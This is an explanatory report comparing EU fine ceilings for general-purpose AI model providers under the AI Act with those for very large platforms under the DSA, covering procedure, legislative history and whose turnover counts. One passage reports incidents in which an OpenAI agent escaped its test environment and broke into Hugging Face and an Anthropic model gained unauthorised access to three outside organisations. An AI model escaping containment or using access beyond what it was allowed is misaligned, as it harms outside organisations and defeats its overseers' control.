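# Fine ceilings for general-purpose AI providers and very large platforms in EU law

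## Who can be fined, by whom and since when

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can fine technology companies under several EU laws, two of which affect AI developers most directly. The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on AI, lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Digital Services Act, or DSA (Regulation (EU) 2022/2065), governs online platforms and search engines, and lets the Commission fine the largest of them up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

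### The companies the two laws cover

A general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do a wide range of tasks and can go into many different products. The AI Act treats the model separately from the AI system, which is the finished product, such as a chatbot, that a company builds on it. The 3 percent ceiling applies to the model's provider, meaning the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market. The Commission's powers reach any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

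An ordinary provider must document its model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The AI Act places extra obligations on providers of the most advanced models. It calls these "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" because they could contribute to large-scale harm, such as a chemical or biological attack or a loss of human control over the AI. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. According to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor, the provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report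 serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

The DSA sorts companies by audience. A very large online platform or search engine ("very large platform" for short) is one that has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and that the Commission has formally designated. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the list includes services run by Meta, Google and X, as well as TikTok, Temu, Booking.com and Zalando, and in August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and, as a search engine, ChatGPT. These companies must assess and then reduce the systemic risks of their services, including the spread of illegal content and harm to elections or to minors. They must also undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. National authorities supervise the smaller platforms, which have fewer duties.

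Several companies have challenged their designation in court. Zalando and Amazon both lost before the EU's General Court and have appealed.

### How a fine comes about

Under both laws, a fine comes at the end of a procedure with the same main stages. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out the details for AI models.

Under the AI Act, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, usually starts with informal talks with providers, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, an official FAQ answer from the European Commission, describes these talks as the "first tool of choice" and says the formal powers are for cases where talking is not enough.

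The first formal step is normally a request for information. The company has to answer, and Stan notes that refusing can itself bring a fine. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a more gradual process, in which the Commission sends a second request to a company that has ignored the first, and the company risks a fine for not answering only after that second request.

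The Commission can also demand access to the model. The implementing regulation allows it to ask for source code and for the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. It can require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the Commission's evaluators are doing.

The next step is the opening of proceedings, which formally starts a case that may end in a fine. The Commission can request information or evaluate a model before opening proceedings, so a request for information is weak evidence that a fine is coming. In an emergency, the Commission can also order interim measures without opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage.

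If the Commission still suspects a breach, it sends the company preliminary findings, a written statement of what it thinks the company did wrong. The company gains access to the Commission's file only at this point. The company's own staff receive the documents cited in the findings, with business secrets blacked out. A short list of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the whole file unredacted, except for the Commission's internal papers. The company then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence.

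After the company replies, the Commission may impose a fine, or close the case if it finds no grounds for one. It can reopen a closed case, for example if the company supplied misleading information. Under either law, a company can also seek to settle by offering commitments to change its practices, which the Commission may then make binding.

A company can challenge a fine before the EU's General Court and then, on points of law, before the Court of Justice. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

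The Commission has five years from the breach to fine a model provider, or five years from the end of the breach if it is continuing. Each investigative step, even a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years in total. For a one-day breach in September 2026, the Commission would ordinarily have until September 2031 to impose a fine, but investigative steps could extend that to September 2036, and any time the case spends before the EU courts could extend it further.

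Throughout this report, "fine ceiling" means the largest fine the law allows. The Commission chooses the actual sum, as it did in December 2025 when it set the first DSA fine, against X, at €120 million. Under the AI Act, the ceiling for a model provider is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion therefore has a ceiling of €300 million, but the Commission could fine it €3 million, or nothing. Any provider with a turnover below €500 million has a ceiling of €15 million.

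### When the duties and the powers began

The Commission designated the first very large platforms under the DSA in April 2023. Their special duties began that August, about two years before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI providers.

Providers of general-purpose models have had to comply with the AI Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office could only engage with providers informally before August 2026, and from then on it could compel them. The AI Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but WSGR Data Advisor notes that it did not change the August 2026 date for model providers. The procedural rules described above followed on 10 August 2026,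 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

A provider that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to bring that model into compliance. The deadline applies to each model separately, so a provider can already be exposed to fines for some models but not yet for others.

### The first requests for information

Within weeks of gaining its new powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, headed "Simple request for information". The lawyer Mätzler, whose firm represents providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), reports this in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He interprets the letters as the end of a very cooperative period and thinks the AI Office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

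The Commission did not publish the recipients' names. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, cites a spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and training. Euractiv links the figure of 30 to copyright alone, and describes a separate set of safety questions for some developers of the most advanced models. Both accounts could be correct if a large group received questions on copyright and a smaller one on safety. Mätzler also writes that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions.

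The copyright letters went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not replied to the Commission's informal questions about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the safety questions covered how developers protect their models, physically and digitally, from theft by humans or AI. The Commission also asked how much access developers give to outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen said some leading developers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months.

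dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission was demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic after cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the incidents behind the demand. An OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient.

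By late November the AI Office was asking the two companies more specific questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, it asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any of these affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also wanted information about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

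Whether these incidents could lead to a fine is disputed. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that this exemption puts testing outside the Act, and the incidents happened during tests. The argument looks strongest for a model that the company had not yet released and weaker for one already on sale in the EU, since the provider's duties to manage risk and keep that model secure apply wherever it is running. No EU court has ruled on the point.

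As of 5 December 2026, there is no public sign that the Commission has opened proceedings or imposed a fine under Article 101, the AI Act's provision on fines for model providers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the Commission's work on OpenAI and Anthropic an investigation, but the only steps on record are requests for information, and the Commission's own account of 25 November mentions no others. Uuk reports an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urge EU leaders to ensure that the Commission follows its requests by using the rest of its powers, including model evaluations, removal of models from the market and fines.

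The table below compares the headline ceilings in the AI Act and the DSA with those in two older EU laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets competition rules for a few very large digital companies known as gatekeepers.

| Law | Who can be fined | Who imposes the fine | Headline ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act (models) | Providers of general-purpose AI models | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
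| DSA | Very large platforms and search engines | European Commission | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
| GDPR | Organisations that handle personal data | National data protection authorities | 4% of worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher |
| DMA | Designated gatekeepers | European Commission | 10% of worldwide annual turnover; 20% for repeated breaches |

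## The 3 percent and 6 percent ceilings compared clause by clause

For a large company that breaks the main duties of either law, the AI Act's ceiling for model providers is half the DSA's ceiling for very large platforms, at 3 percent of worldwide turnover rather than 6 percent. If the company's worldwide turnover is below €250 million, the AI Act's ceiling for breaking the main duties is higher than the DSA's. For a company that withholds information or blocks an investigation, the AI Act's ceiling is at least three times the DSA's.

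### Article 101 of the AI Act

Article 101 sets one ceiling for four kinds of conduct. In the current text, which the European Commission's *Article 101* reproduces with all amendments up to 27 July 2026, the Commission may fine a model provider that has intentionally or negligently:

- breached "the relevant provisions" of the Act;
- failed to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
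- failed to carry out a measure that the Commission requested under Article 93;
- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

The Article does not list the relevant provisions. In practice they are the general duties of all model providers and the extra duties for models with systemic risk. The same ceiling applies to all of them, so a provider that neglected to publish its training summary would face the same maximum fine as one that left a dangerous model open to theft. The Commission could distinguish the two cases only through the actual fine it chose.

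Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider take steps to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that keeps selling a model after the Commission has requested its withdrawal can be fined for that refusal, separately from any fault in the model.

The condition of intent or negligence applies to all four kinds of conduct. The Commission can fine a provider for carelessness without proving intent, but not for a failure that a careful company could not have avoided. Article 101 does not define negligence, and good practice in this field changes within months, so the Commission and providers are likely to argue about what a careful provider would have done.

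When the Commission sets a model provider's fine under Article 101, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, with due regard to proportionality and appropriateness. The fine must also be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Article 99, which governs fines for AI systems, has a longer list of ten factors, according to the marked-up text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They include the company's size and market share, its profit from the breach, its cooperation, whether it reported the breach itself, and whether another authority has already fined it for the same conduct. The Commission could probably weigh most of these under proportionality, but Article 101 does not oblige it to.

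The Commission must also take into account any commitments the provider has made, either to the Commission under Article 93 or in a code of practice. The main code is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties. According to the trade news site PPC Land (2026), Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to the code and Meta declined. Signing would presumably lower a fine, but Article 101 contains no fixed discount and no rule that commitments count in the provider's favour. If a company signed the code and then ignored it, the Commission could treat the broken promise as evidence of negligence.

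The wording of Article 101 does not settle whether a provider that breaks a duty and then misleads the Commission about it faces one ceiling of 3 percent or two, and no case has tested this. The Commission could argue that separate acts justify separate fines, each with its own ceiling.

### Articles 73 and 74 of the DSA

The DSA separates the finding of a breach from the fine. In the text that the Council of the European Union (2022) published, Article 73 obliges the Commission to adopt a non-compliance decision, its formal finding of a breach, if it finds that a very large platform has broken any of the following:

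- the relevant provisions of the DSA;
- an order for interim measures;
- a commitment that the Commission had made binding.

In that decision the Commission must order the company to comply within a reasonable period. It can also impose a fine under Article 74 of up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover if the company acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission can therefore still find against a platform that acted without intent or negligence and order it to change its conduct. The AI Act has no such combined decision for models. The Commission fines providers under Article 101 and requests changes separately under Article 93.

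Article 74 has a second ceiling, of 1 percent, for obstructing an investigation. It applies when a company supplies wrong or misleading information, does not answer a formal decision requiring it to provide information, does not correct a staff member's wrong answer, or refuses an inspection. It also applies when a company does not comply with a monitoring measure, such as an order to explain its algorithms, or misuses documents from the Commission's file. The Commission can also impose these fines on outsiders, including the auditors who check a platform's compliance, whereas Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines only on the model provider.

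The DSA bases the amount of a fine on nearly the same factors as the AI Act. Both consider the infringement's nature, gravity and duration, and the DSA adds recurrence. For the 1 percent fines, the Commission also considers how much the company delayed the proceedings. Article 74 does not provide for a lower fine if a company has signed a code of conduct. Codes become relevant only later, when a platform that has breached its special duties must draw up an action plan, which can include a commitment to join one.

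### What obstruction can cost

The table below sets the two laws side by side. For the AI Act, "3%" includes the €15 million alternative.

| Conduct | AI Act (model providers) | DSA (very large platforms) |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the main duties | 3% | 6% |
| Wrong or misleading information | 3% | 1% |
| No answer to an information request | 3% | 1%, if the request took the form of a decision |
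| Refusal of access to a model (AI Act) or to algorithms and databases (DSA) | 3% | 1% |
| Refusal of an inspection of premises | No specific ground | 1% |
| Breach of an interim order | No specific ground | 6% |
| Breach of a binding commitment | No specific ground | 6% |

Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion holds documents that would prove a serious breach. Under the DSA, it risks a fine of up to €200 million for withholding them and up to €1.2 billion for the breach itself, so concealment may look like the smaller financial risk. Under the AI Act, both ceilings are €600 million, so the company gains nothing by risking the fine for withholding documents instead of the fine for the breach.

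That calculation omits the DSA's daily penalties for a company that keeps refusing. It also omits the possibility that, under either law, the Commission may eventually get the evidence another way and fine the company for the breach as well. A late or incomplete answer to the AI Office would not always bring a fine near 3 percent, because the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

Still, the single tier is unusual even within the AI Act, which sets a lower ceiling of 1 percent or €7.5 million for companies that give national authorities wrong information about an AI system. Model providers have no lower tier for information offences. One possible justification is that most of the evidence about a model is inside the company that built it. A regulator can examine a social network from the outside by opening an account or collecting public posts, but it can learn much less about how a developer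 tested a model or protected its weights unless the developer cooperates.

A provider that thinks a demand for access is excessive must still grant it or risk a fine at the level of a substantive breach. The Commission's draft procedural rules of March 2026 listed "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider" among the possible forms of access. PPC Land reports that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected that this standard was inconsistent because it would vary from company to company. The association also complained that a provider could not contest the terms before it had to comply. The final regulation keeps the reference to employee-level access but requires the access to be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation.

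The laws also differ on whether a company can be fined for ignoring a request for information. Under the DSA, the Commission can ask for information either by "simple request" or by formal decision, and a platform that ignores a simple request does not risk a fine for that alone. Article 101 of the AI Act makes no such distinction, so failing to comply with a request is enough for a fine. The AI Office may choose to send a second request before it threatens a fine, as Euractiv has described, but from the wording of Article 101 this appears to be Commission policy rather than a right of the provider.

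Unlike the DSA, Article 101 of the AI Act does not list breach of an interim order or of a binding commitment as a ground for a fine. A provider that defied an interim order might well still face a fine, because the Commission could pursue the underlying breach or request the same measure again under Article 93. If a provider breaks a commitment, the Commission can reopen the case. In either case, the Commission must take an extra step that the DSA does not require.

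### The €15 million alternative

The DSA ceiling is a pure percentage. The AI Act's fixed sum takes over below a turnover of €500 million, the point at which 3 percent comes to exactly €15 million:

€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million

There is a second crossing point, at which the AI Act's €15 million equals 6 percent of turnover:

€15 million ÷ 0.06 = €250 million

A company with turnover below €250 million has a higher fine ceiling as a model provider than a 6 percent rule would give it.

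| Worldwide annual turnover | AI Act ceiling | AI Act ceiling as a share of turnover | 6% of turnover, as under the DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 million | €15 million | 150% | €0.6 million |
| €100 million | €15 million | 15% | €6 million |
| €250 million | €15 million | 6% | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | 3% | €30 million |
| €1 billion | €30 million | 3% | €60 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | 3% | €1.2 billion |

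The fixed sum matters most for a company with a powerful model and little revenue. A laboratory that has raised billions but has no revenue yet would have an AI Act ceiling of €15 million and, if the DSA applied to it, a DSA ceiling of zero. The €15 million would be a small sum for that laboratory, but it could put a start-up with ten employees out of business.

For AI systems, Article 99(6) of the AI Act caps fines on small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) at the percentage or the fixed sum, whichever is lower, instead of whichever is higher. SMEs are broadly firms with fewer than 250 staff and no more than €50 million in turnover. Article 101 has no such rule for SMEs, and Article 99(6) does not apply to Article 101 fines because it covers only fines "referred to in this Article".

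If a firm with an annual turnover of €20 million makes a high-risk AI system and breaches its duties as a provider, its fine is capped at 3 percent of turnover, or €600,000. If the same firm makes a general-purpose model and breaches its duties, the cap is €15 million, which is 25 times as much and three quarters of its annual turnover.

The AI Omnibus did not change this. The European Commission proposed the amendments partly to extend the special treatment of SMEs, including on penalties, to "small mid-caps", the next size up. A small mid-cap has fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million, according to ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026), a guide from a trade association for small technology firms. The final law added Article 99(6a), which gives small mid-caps the lower of the two amounts for most breaches, though not for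 prohibited AI practices. Like the rule for SMEs, it applies only to fines under Article 99. The Commission's online edition of the Act marks every passage that the Omnibus amended, and Article 101 has no such mark.

The law sets a lower ceiling for small providers of AI systems, but a small model provider has to argue for a lower fine and thus depends on the Commission's restraint and ultimately on the EU courts. Proportionality is a legal limit, and a fine of €15 million on a firm with €20 million in revenue would be hard to defend for anything but a very grave breach. There may also be a reason for the omission. Article 99 has to bind the authorities of 27 member states, which might otherwise differ widely in how they treat small firms, whereas the Commission alone applies Article 101.

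### The rules of procedure

Article 101 left the details of procedure to the Commission, which set them out in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755. Many of these details match the DSA's, including the power to investigate before opening proceedings and the time limits for imposing a fine. Under both laws, the Commission then has five years to collect the fine.

A model provider gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, compared with at least 14 under the DSA. The March 2026 draft also had 14 days, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), and the Commission lengthened the period after a public consultation. A provider can apply for an extension, but only before the deadline passes.

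The rules on interim measures are stricter for model providers. Under the DSA, the Commission can order such measures only in proceedings that could end in a non-compliance decision, and only to prevent serious damage to the users of the service. Under the AI Act rules, it can act before proceedings begin, and the damage can be to health, safety or other public interests, whether or not the people at risk use the model. Read literally, these rules give the Commission this power only until it opens proceedings, after which it would have to rely on Article 93.

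The DSA's limitation periods are in the law itself, so changing them would take a vote of the European Parliament and the Council. Those for model providers are in the implementing regulation, which the Commission can amend with the backing of a committee of member states. The events that restart the limitation period also differ slightly. Under the DSA, steps by national regulators count as well as the Commission's own. Under the AI Act rules, inviting a provider to a structured dialogue about its safety measures is enough to give the Commission more time to fine it.

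The two laws also give third parties different roles. Under the DSA, a board of national regulators comments on the preliminary findings, and the Commission must take "utmost account" of its views. The AI Act's equivalent board has no such role and only receives information about fines "as appropriate". However, the AI Act lets a company that builds products on someone else's model complain to the Commission about the provider. If such a complaint started the proceedings, the Commission must let the complainant comment before closing them.

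Finally, the DSA requires the Commission to publish its decisions on non-compliance, fines and binding commitments, including the company's name and any penalty. Neither Article 101 nor the implementing regulation contains that duty. The difference matters because publicity is part of what makes a fine unpleasant. The Commission would almost certainly announce a large fine against a well-known developer, but a small fine, or a case closed without one, could more easily go unnoticed.

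### How the figure became 3 percent

The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, had no rules specifically for general-purpose models and so no fine specifically for their providers. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act* (2022) lists the proposal's three ceilings on fines: 6 percent of turnover or €30 million for prohibited practices and breaches of the data-quality rules, 4 percent or €20 million for most other breaches, and 2 percent or €10 million for incorrect information.

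The Council, which represents the member states' governments, kept a top ceiling of 6 percent in its drafts. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French Presidency of EU Council specifies amount of fines applicable* reported that a 2022 version had a separate 3 percent cap for SMEs and start-ups. That cap was a concession to small firms and has no evident connection with the current 3 percent ceiling for general-purpose AI providers. The governments' negotiating position, agreed in December 2022, left the Commission to define these providers' duties later. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* gives the fines in that position as up to 4 percent or €20 million.

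The European Parliament was the first to propose a specific fine ceiling for model providers. Its position of June 2023 included duties for providers of "foundation models", then the usual term for what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models. Slaughter and May's *In the global race to regulate AI, will the EU get there* reports that the proposed fine for those providers was up to 2 percent of turnover or €10 million. At the same time, Parliament wanted to raise the ceiling for prohibited practices to 7 percent or €40 million. According to the online commentary *Fines/Penalties*, its scheme had four tiers, of 7, 4, 2 and 1 percent, with model providers in the third.

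The two sides and the Commission then met in trilogues, the closed negotiations that settle the text of an EU law. In late 2023, a note from the Council of the European Union (2023) listed twelve topics for the fifth round, including fines and foundation models. In a later note, dated 28 November, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2023), the Council's presidency described its draft compromise on models as containing "only very limited obligations", which the new AI Office would enforce and providers would meet largely through codes of practice. The presidency explained the duties and supervision but not the size of fines.

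Negotiators reached agreement in December 2023. A&O Shearman's *Compromise reached on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* summarises the fines as 7 percent or €35 million for prohibited practices, 1.5 percent or €7.5 million for incorrect information, and 3 percent or €15 million for any other breach. Agence Europe reported the same three tiers. The final Act kept the 3 percent figure for model providers and lowered the figure for incorrect information about AI systems from 1.5 to 1 percent.

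| Stage | Prohibited practices | Most other duties | Incorrect information | Model providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, 2021 | 6% or €30m | 4% or €20m | 2% or €10m | No specific rules |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | 7% or €40m | 4% or 2% | 1% | 2% or €10m |
| Political agreement, December 2023 | 7% or €35m | 3% or €15m | 1.5% or €7.5m | 3% or €15m |
| Final Act, 2024 | 7% or €35m | 3% or €15m | 1% or €7.5m | 3% or €15m |

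There appears to be no public record of why the negotiators chose 3 percent for models, or of anyone comparing it with the 6 percent in the DSA. The Act's preamble refers to "appropriate levels of fines" for model providers but does not explain what makes a level appropriate.

The negotiators may have set the ceiling for models by splitting the difference. The general tier in the Commission's proposal was 4 percent or €20 million, and Parliament's figure for models was 2 percent or €10 million. The agreed 3 percent and €15 million are exactly halfway between them. The percentage for incorrect information was also set at the midpoint, 1.5, between proposals of 2 and 1. If the negotiators did split the difference, the ceiling for models is half the DSA's by coincidence, because it came from a bargain over the AI Act's general scale of fines in which the DSA played no part. This is an inference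 from the arithmetic, and a participant in the talks could easily disprove it.

The record does give a reason for a different concession, the delay before fines apply. The text that the member states' ambassadors endorsed on 2 February 2024 already contained the present ceiling on fines for model providers. It also provided that fines would start one year after the duties, to allow providers "sufficient time to adapt". So the negotiators did consider how strict to be with model providers.

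### Arguments for and against the gap

Without an official reason for the 3 percent ceiling, the best argument for it is probably consistency within the AI Act. The same ceiling of 3 percent or €15 million applies to companies that make high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants. It would be odd if a developer that failed to document its model properly risked a 6 percent fine, twice as much as a company that sold an unsafe high-risk system.

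The 3 percent ceiling is harder to justify for models with systemic risk. A developer that ignores a risk of mass casualties faces the same ceiling, as a share of turnover, as a large company that does not tell people they are talking to a chatbot. Given the harm these models could contribute to, a reckless breach of their providers' duties seems closer in seriousness to the prohibited practices, which have a 7 percent ceiling, than to a missing document. The legislators could have kept 3 percent for ordinary model duties and set a higher ceiling for systemic risk.

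Another argument for the lower figure is that the duties are limited and new, and that a company should not face a ruinous fine for misjudging a standard that is still forming. The presidency called the duties "very limited" in 2023, and nobody yet knows exactly what EU courts will expect of a provider that has to assess and reduce systemic risk. But the need to prove negligence and the duty to keep fines proportionate already protect a provider that made a reasonable mistake. The Act as adopted also reaches more models than the presidency's draft, because it presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, while the draft set that threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>.

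Defenders of the gap can also point out that the Commission can do more than fine a provider. It can have a model withdrawn from the EU market, which could cost a large developer far more than 3 percent of turnover. The DSA's nearest equivalent is slower. If a breach persists and causes serious harm after the Commission has exhausted its other powers, the Commission can ask a national regulator to seek a court order temporarily restricting access to the service. But withdrawing a model would also hurt every business and user in the EU that relies on it, so the Commission may hesitate to do so except in an emergency. It would then have to rely on fines for other serious breaches.

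Article 52 of the DSA requires member states to set the same 6 percent maximum for the smaller services that national authorities supervise, so the size of very large platforms does not explain why the DSA's ceiling is higher than the AI Act's. A percentage also adjusts to company size on its own, and for very small companies the AI Act's ceiling is higher. A better explanation is that a platform directly controls what its users see, while a model often reaches the public through other companies' products, and those companies have duties and fines of their own. This explanation holds for a developer that only licenses its model to others, but it is much weaker for one that runs a popular chatbot on the same model.

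The strongest objection to a 3 percent ceiling is that it prevents higher fines only in the worst cases, where a regulator most needs discretion. Under a 6 percent ceiling, the Commission could still fine a provider 1 percent, or nothing, if it deserved leniency. However, companies and their investors have to plan for the maximum fine, and a higher one might lead some developers to release models late in the EU or not at all. Legislators may also have wanted to limit how much money a new and untested office could take from a company in a single decision.

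## Whose turnover counts, and from which year

The AI Act and the DSA express their ceilings as a share of turnover, so the maximum fine in euros depends on whose turnover the Commission counts and for which year. Either choice can change the maximum more than the difference between 3 and 6 percent does. For example, if a subsidiary has a turnover of €1 billion and its group has a turnover of €100 billion, a 6 percent ceiling on the subsidiary's turnover is €60 million, while a 3 percent ceiling on the group's turnover is €3 billion.

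### The undertaking in competition law

EU competition law calls the whole business behind a company an "undertaking". The term covers any entity engaged in an economic activity, whatever its legal form and however it is funded. Several companies, or several companies and a person, can form one undertaking if they operate as a single economic unit. The usual test is whether a parent company has decisive influence over its subsidiary, so that the subsidiary follows the parent's instructions instead of deciding its own conduct in the market. If the parent owns all the shares, the Commission may presume this influence unless the company proves otherwise.

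The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has also applied the concept to data protection fines. *Deutsche Wohnen* (Case C-807/21, 2023) concerned a German landlord that held about 163,000 homes through subsidiaries. In 2019 Berlin's data protection authority fined the parent company about €14.4 million for not ensuring that it erased tenants' data it no longer needed. A Berlin court closed the case because, under German law, the authority first had to attribute the breach to a particular person, such as a director.

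The CJEU held that authorities must be able to fine a company directly. It also held that whether they can do so depends on the GDPR's rules about who is responsible for the data, and that the undertaking matters only for the size of the fine. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Court based the maximum fine on the whole undertaking's worldwide turnover in the "previous business year".

*ILVA*, decided in February 2025, shows how much the choice of turnover can affect a fine. Danish prosecutors accused ILVA, a Danish furniture chain owned by the Lars Larsen Group, of breaching the GDPR in storing the data of at least 350,000 former customers. They asked for a fine of about €201,000, taking the group's turnover into account. A court in Aarhus fined the chain about €13,400 and refused to consider the group because the prosecutors had charged only ILVA.

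An appeal court then asked the CJEU which turnover counted. The CJEU held in *Arrêt de la Cour (cinquième chambre)* (2025) that the group's turnover sets the maximum. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that this applies even if the parent was not responsible for the breach. The judgment uses figures from the financial year 2016/17, when the group's turnover was about €881 million and ILVA's was about €241 million. At the GDPR's top rate of 4 percent, the group's turnover gives a ceiling of about €35 million. ILVA's own turnover gives less than €10 million, so the GDPR's fixed €20 million ceiling would apply instead.

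The CJEU also distinguished this ceiling from the amount of the fine. Below the ceiling, an authority must weigh the gravity and duration of the breach, whether the company acted deliberately, and several other factors. The fine must also be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, which depends partly on the company's real economic capacity, and belonging to a large group may increase that capacity. A rich parent therefore raises the ceiling automatically but is only one consideration in setting the fine. Even the €201,000 fine that the Danish prosecutors sought was well under 1 percent of the €35 million maximum.

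### "Provider" or "undertaking"

The GDPR applies its percentage "in the case of an undertaking", and its preamble gives "undertaking" the meaning it has in competition law. The DSA applies its percentage to the turnover of the "provider", but defines turnover, by reference to the EU's Merger Regulation, as the amount an undertaking earns.

Under the Merger Regulation, a group's turnover includes that of the company itself, the companies it controls, the companies that control it, and any others under the same control. Control can mean more than half of the capital or votes, the power to appoint more than half of the board, or the right to manage the company's affairs. If a cloud company owned a minority stake in an AI developer and had none of these rights, its turnover would therefore not count towards the developer's.

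The AI Act has no such cross-reference for model providers. Article 101, in the European Commission's current edition, limits fines on providers to 3 percent of "their annual total worldwide turnover". The Act does not define turnover. Its definition of a provider includes a company that has someone else develop a model and markets it under its own name, but does not mention undertakings. Article 99, on fines for AI systems, does use the word "undertaking".

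| Law | Word in the fining provision | Who can receive the fine | Whose turnover sets the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Undertaking | The organisation responsible for the data | The whole undertaking, as the CJEU has confirmed |
| DSA | Provider, with turnover defined through the undertaking | The whole economic unit, in the Commission's view | The whole undertaking |
| AI Act (models) | Provider, with turnover undefined | The provider; nobody has tested whether this includes a parent | Untested |

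### A subsidiary's model and a parent's revenue

The gap in the AI Act matters most when a subsidiary makes the model and its parent earns the revenue. Google DeepMind, for example, is the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which earns most of its revenue from advertising.

The practical case for counting the parent's revenue is that a group could otherwise lower its ceiling by placing its models on the market through a small subsidiary. If the subsidiary's turnover were below €500 million, the ceiling would be €15 million, however large the group. The parent may also decide how much to spend on safety and when to release a model, and a fine based only on the subsidiary's turnover could be too small to influence those decisions.

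This view also has legal support. Like the GDPR, Article 101 requires fines to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and in *ILVA* the CJEU reasoned that a fine cannot meet those conditions unless it reflects the payer's real economic capacity. However, that reasoning concerned the amount of the fine; for the ceiling, the Court relied on the word "undertaking" in the GDPR's text and preamble.

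The wording of Article 101 is the best argument on the other side. The legislators used "undertaking" in Article 99 and in the GDPR, and defined turnover in the DSA, but did neither for model providers. A court could conclude that they meant something different. Companies are entitled to know from the text of a law how large a penalty they risk, so judges may hesitate to multiply the ceiling by reading an unwritten concept into Article 101. A parent could add that its advertising or hardware business had nothing to do with the breach. That point seems weaker, because the Commission can take it into account when it sets the actual fine.

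The broad reading still seems more likely to prevail, mainly because the narrow reading would make the ceiling easy to avoid. The Commission will almost certainly argue for the broad reading, given how it has interpreted "provider" in the DSA.

The dispute may matter less for Google than it appears to. Gemini carries Google's name, so the Commission could treat Google as the provider even if another Alphabet company develops the model, and Google brings in nearly all of Alphabet's revenue. The dispute matters more for a subsidiary that sells a model under its own brand, as xAI does with Grok.

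### Who is the provider of X?

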